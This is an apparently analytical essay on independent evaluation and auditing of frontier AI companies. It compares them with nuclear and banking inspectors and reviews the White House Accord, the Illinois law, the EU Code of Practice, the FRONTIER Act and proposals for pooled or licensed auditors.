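The closest existing parallel to an embedded evaluator may be the resident inspector at an American nuclear power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, permanently stations inspectors at each operating plant. Its rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees, which is what Sam Altman promised AI evaluators. The plant must give them free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

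The plant cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, but it pays for them indirectly, because the commission recovers most of its budget from industry fees. The inspectors' findings can lead to fines or an order to shut down. The commission also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and for many years the limit was seven years.

Bank examiners have similar powers. American law requires regular on-site examinations, and examiners may question a bank's officers under oath. The regulators they work for can order a bank to stop a risky practice or remove an executive. METR's staff at Anthropic have none of these powers.

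Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage grew. Its inspector general later found that the commission had let the owner postpone an inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost.

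Banking shows that supervisors can compete to be lenient when companies choose among them. Until 2011, a lender could move to the Office of Thrift Supervision by changing its charter type, and the Office depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Washington Mutual, the largest of these lenders, supplied more than a tenth of the Office's revenue and collapsed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the Office two years later. A law that lets AI companies pick from a list of licensed verifiers could create the same competition.

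For AI, the European Commission comes closest to having an inspector's powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The company does not choose the experts and cannot dismiss them. But the Commission can use this power only in certain cases, for example when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies. It therefore does not have a permanent place inside the company.

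It would also need many more specialists to evaluate every leading model closely. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in the audits that need the deepest access to models. Stein estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for this work. Private auditors under public oversight could handle more routine matters, such as a company's governance.

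### What companies now have to do

The most urgent deadline is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the September signing of the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord had no dates at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

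Each company will hire its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so the first auditors may start work before there is much to audit, and then check each company against standards it wrote for itself. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has considered giving the Accord legal force. If it does, it should also settle who chooses the auditors.

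Illinois is the first American state with a binding audit duty. From 2028, its law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an independent auditor each year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture would count.

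Under the Illinois law, the auditor has a right to all "materials" it reasonably needs, but the law doesn't mention interviews with staff. The developer redacts the report itself before publishing it. The audit provisions also don't restrict the developer from dismissing its auditor partway through the year. It would have to find another, but it could look for a more lenient one.

Laws in California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but do not require an audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. California may also have begun to license evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list its SB 813 as enacted in September 2026. By their account, a state agency is due to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 2028, but developers do not have to use them. AI Frontiers describes the same bill as having failed, so its status needs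 checking before anyone relies on it.

In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to appoint qualified external evaluators to test their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it to avoid evaluation by making unattractive offers. Signatories also promise free access to evaluators who test a model after release, and promise not to retaliate against them legally or technically for good-faith work. These promises are closer to the full safe harbour proposed in 2024 than the texts of September 2026 are.

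The most ambitious bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows it pending in committee, so it will probably lapse when this Congress ends in January. The bill would require developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and took in more than $50 million to have a yearly audit, on much the same terms as in Illinois. Developers that spent at least $10 billion and took in more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months.

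The IVO could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and a developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The department could revoke the IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out to be too dangerous. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, praises this combination of competing verifiers and a government that can remove the bad ones.

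The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than it looks. A developer might drop a strict IVO within months, while a failure bad enough for a lenient one to lose its licence might take years to appear or never happen. The bill lets the developer choose its IVO, has no rule against dismissing it, and leaves the rules on IVOs' funding to later regulations.

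| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Can the company dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company | The company, as far as is known | No known limit |
| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | The company | The company may, whatever the result | The audit rules don't prevent it |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The company | Not fixed | No general bar, but no retaliation against those testing released models |
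| Evaluation by the European Commission | The Commission | Not the company's choice | No |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | The company | The company may, whatever the result | The bill doesn't prevent it |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | The company, from licensed IVOs | Left to regulations | The bill doesn't prevent it |
| Kalkar and colleagues' pool (proposal) | A committee of the fund | Compulsory fees from companies | No, but it may object to a conflict or a missing qualification |

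Lawmakers could reduce the risk of dismissal without creating a pool of evaluators. When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois could apply the same rule to AI companies before its first audits in 2028. The rule would cost very little and would work even with only a few evaluators.

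### Two designs and the question of scope

Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. agree that companies should not be able to shop for a friendly auditor, but they differ on how much has to change. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage et al., envisages a market of private auditors overseen by an accreditor, with standard terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but does not make a pooled fund one of its main recommendations. Kalkar et al. would take both the choice and the payment of auditors away from the company. Their design addresses the conflict of interest more directly, but it needs a law and several institutions that don't exist. The private market could start sooner, but the conflict of interest would remain.

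Proposals also differ on what auditors should examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company as a whole, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular system in a particular use, such as an AI tutor in schools, and would not let a company apply the finding to anything else.

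The company-wide view fits embedded evaluators better, because the dangers they were brought in to evaluate arise before there is any product to test. But Kalkar and colleagues are right that a good report on a company does little to help a school decide whether to buy its AI tutor. They also object that current laws concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. That criticism applies to the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, but less to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which also covers harms such as addiction to AI.

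Both designs come from people with an interest in the outcome, because more compulsory evaluation would mean more work for evaluators. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and four members of a foundation for independent AI evaluation wrote the IVO paper.

The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that the scope of an audit requirement also matters, citing a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Changing who paid the auditors would not have fixed this, because the law left employers considerable room to decide whether their tools were covered. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

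The Illinois law could fail in a similar way. Its auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law, including the safety framework that the developer wrote. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, even with a strict auditor. The FRONTIER Act's IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which is harder but more useful.

The Center's staff also worry that evaluators and company employees have social ties and share assumptions. No method of assignment can correct this, because a fund can only choose among existing evaluators. The fund could pay to train people from other fields, and Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for newcomers, but this would be slow.
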